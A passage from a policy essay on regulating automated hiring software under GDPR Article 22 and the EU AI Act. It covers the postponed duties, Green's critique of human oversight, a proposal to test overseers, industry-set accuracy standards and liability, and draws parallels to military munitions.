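The 2,850 rejections look solely automated. The chain might try to escape the rule by having the recruiter click "confirm" on each one. Reviewing each application for two minutes would take 95 hours, while confirming each in five seconds would take about four. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities rules out such token involvement. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. These interpretations make the rule harder to escape, but whether it applies still depends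 on how much a person contributed to the decision. The rule doesn't require anyone to ask why so few of the employees in the training data had taken a break.

The AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. If a supermarket chain uses a software company's hiring tool, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

| Article | Who | Main duty | In this case |
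|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the lifecycle | Ask whom a penalty for career breaks would hurt |
| 10 | Provider | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and look for bias | Notice how few employees in the records took a break |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Show why an application scored low |
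| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure how often good applicants score low, and state the software's accuracy in the instructions |
| 17 | Provider | Run a quality management system with written procedures and responsibilities | Make someone answerable for each new version |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and assign competent overseers | Give a trained recruiter the authority to reverse rejections |

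An inspector with the company's data records could find the fault before anyone applied for a job. The chain could not fix the fault alone, because it has never seen those records. The company cannot give the recruiter more time.

### What applies now

As of December 2026, none of the six duties in the table applies to hiring software. They were due to apply on August 2, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products such as machinery, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

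Systems already on the market before the new date may escape the duties for longer. According to the compliance company Modulos, they are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The software company would then have a reason to describe each update as minor, much as the official did with version 6 of the munition.

Article 22 still applies, and so does the AI Act's ban on most software that infers people's emotions at work. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The July law weakened this duty. They must now take measures to support the development of that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant who wants to use these two laws therefore has to rely mainly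 on Article 22.

### Whether anyone has tested the overseers

Both rules assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that make this assumption about government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and a third group calls for meaningful human involvement. Green compared what these policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms.

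Green found two flaws in these policies. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them and help agencies and vendors shift blame to the official who made the final decision.

Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

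The 2025 survey of automation-bias studies described earlier found weaker effects, or none, among experts doing realistic tasks, so Green's first finding is too sweeping for trained staff. The survey also supports the first stage of the proposal, because if the quality of oversight varies this much between settings, an agency needs to test its own people. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to test whether they can resist it.

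Such a test need not be expensive. The supermarket chain could give its recruiters 200 applications, including 20 good ones that the software had wrongly scored low, and count how many of those 20 they catch. If they caught 14, the chain would estimate that its recruiters catch 70% of such errors, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. The chain would still learn more about its recruiters' oversight from this rough estimate than from a policy stating that they have the final say.

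The second stage is harder to apply to every algorithm. A city with dozens of minor ones could not hold a serious public debate on each, so it would probably have to reserve full review for algorithms that affect people's liberty, income or safety.

Before testing overseers, an institution also has to decide what they are for. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whose list of nine roles DiNapoli used, warn of what they call the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness without asking whether the combination will work. Crootof and colleagues want them to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead.

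At the supermarket, the work of oversight would depend on its purpose. A recruiter meant to catch wrongful rejections has to read at least a sample of the 2,850 applications. One meant to give applicants a hearing can wait for complaints, but must be easy to reach and able to change the result. Someone meant to take responsibility for the software needs the authority to stop using it. The recruiter who interviews the top 150 does none of this for the people the software rejected.

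### Who decides what is accurate enough

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. Their standards are voluntary, but few companies will want to ignore them, because a company that follows one is legally presumed to have complied, as the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* explains. Companies also check most high-risk systems themselves, a concession industry won by lobbying, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025).

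The standards bodies missed their deadline of August 2025. In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, June 2026), the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues that companies are instead setting the standards by which others will judge them. If nobody has published an acceptable error rate for hiring software, the software company has to choose one and write it down. When a rejected applicant sues, the court may have no other starting point.

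In US employment law, federal guidelines from 1978 set an outside standard for comparing the rates at which a hiring test passes different groups. As a rule of thumb, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose half of the supermarket's 3,000 applicants are women, and the software puts 90 men and 60 women in the top 150. The rates are 6% and 4%, so the ratio is 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold. That wouldn't prove discrimination, but the employer would have to explain it, even if the software company considered the ratio acceptable. Cofone points out that the guidelines were written for paper-and-pencil tests and fit AI badly, so here too companies are filling in the details themselves.

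Cofone illustrates the harm with the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. With no published standard for error rates or human review, nothing outside the agency forced it to correct the system early. That explanation is plausible, but a standard would have helped only if someone had measured the errors and had the power to act on them.

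Standards also have to settle conflicts between duties. The most accurate hiring software, which Article 15 favors, might combine hundreds of signals in a way no recruiter could follow. A simple points system, which Article 14 favors, would be easier to oversee but worse at predicting who will do well. Engineers can measure the trade-off, but how much accuracy to give up for oversight is partly a legal and political choice. Cofone wants lawyers and engineers to draft such provisions together, because a text that one group writes and the other only reviews tends to keep the first group's way of thinking.

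Defenders of the European approach have several answers. As Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the EU has long relied on technical standards for product safety. *European standardization in flux* argues that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has strong means of influencing the standards bodies. The Commission can also write common specifications itself, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, recommends for risks to safety and fundamental rights that the standards miss. The July amendment requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", and the postponement gives the standards bodies more time to finish them.

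These replies show that public bodies could take the job back, but not that they have. It is also easier to agree on how hot the outside of a toaster may get than on how many good applicants an employer may wrongly reject. Cofone's test is sensible: a regulator must be able to judge a company's compliance against something other than the company's choices. Industry may meanwhile make its role more formal. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three companies were planning a body modeled on FINRA, through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. A shared standard would at least let outsiders compare the companies, even if the companies wrote it.

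### Who pays when the system fails

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organizations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less money and power, and are not in the best position to find risks or prevent harm. British law applies mainly when someone deploys a system, and regulators have no power to test one before its release.

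For example, the software company's contract might cap its liability at the annual fee of £20,000. If 60 applicants each won £5,000 from the supermarket chain for discrimination, the chain would owe £300,000 and could recover at most £20,000 from the software company, even though the fault lay in training data the chain had never seen.

The committee wants organizations to have duties at every stage of an AI system's lifecycle that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval before release, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee thought the EU's AI Act might be a useful starting point for these duties. The committee also held that having a human in the loop does not by itself make human involvement meaningful.

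One reply is that existing law already covers developers. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness said that data protection and equality law apply to AI just as they do to other statistical methods. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in July that English law can generally deal with harm caused by AI.

But the taskforce also expects contracts to remain the main way of allocating AI risk within a supply chain, with negligence claims as the likely fallback, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. This supports the committee's complaint, because the stronger party usually has more influence over a contract. An applicant who sues the developer for negligence would have to show what the developer did wrong, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's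 files. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a US law article, argues that such contracts distance AI makers from the harm they cause, and proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to the makers.

The July amendment to the EU Act deals with part of the information problem. Suppose the software company built its product by adapting another firm's general-purpose system for hiring. The official text of the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original firm to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The firm can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is reasonable for a firm that doesn't want its system used for hiring, but cautious lawyers can also easily use it just to avoid the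 duty.

### What an army could copy

The duty to pass on known failure modes, such as the munition's trouble with cranes, would work well for weapons, and an army could write it into its supply contracts. An army has more bargaining power than a regional supermarket chain, so it should also find it easier to refuse terms that leave it with all the risk, but more often its problem is not knowing what to ask for.

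Armies could also copy the practice of testing overseers. Before approving a munition that waits for an operator's consent, officials could have operators review 200 flagged vehicles, 20 of them civilian, at the speed they would face in battle. If the operators rejected only 10 of the civilian vehicles, officials would know that the approval step is not a strong safeguard. Before designing the test, they would have to decide whether the operator is there to catch misidentified vehicles, to notice civilians nearby or to take responsibility, because a close-up picture of a truck helps with the first task but not much with the second.

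Other parts of the civilian approach don't transfer to weapons. A rejected applicant can ask a person to review the decision, and the supermarket can still offer an interview. This right to human intervention after a decision is a central safeguard in Article 22, but it can't help the driver of the pump truck because nobody can reverse a strike, so any human check has to come before the attack.

The AI Act also relies on national authorities that can demand a company's documents, order it to withdraw a system and fine it. No outside regulator has these powers over an army's weapons, so Cofone's objection is stronger for weapons than for hiring software. A legislature can do some of this work, as the US Congress does by requiring reports on waivers, but it depends on the military for most of its information.

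Secrecy rules out full public review in Green's second stage. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned which type of tarpaulin confuses the munition could use it as protection. It is less clear whether an army should keep secret how often the munition mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. Construction firms that knew it confuses concrete pumps with launchers could keep their trucks out of the valley, but the enemy could park pump trucks there as decoys. An army could show such figures to a legislative committee in closed session. Allies that buy the same munition could also check each other's test reports under secrecy agreements, which would give the army at least one reviewer that does not answer to its own government.
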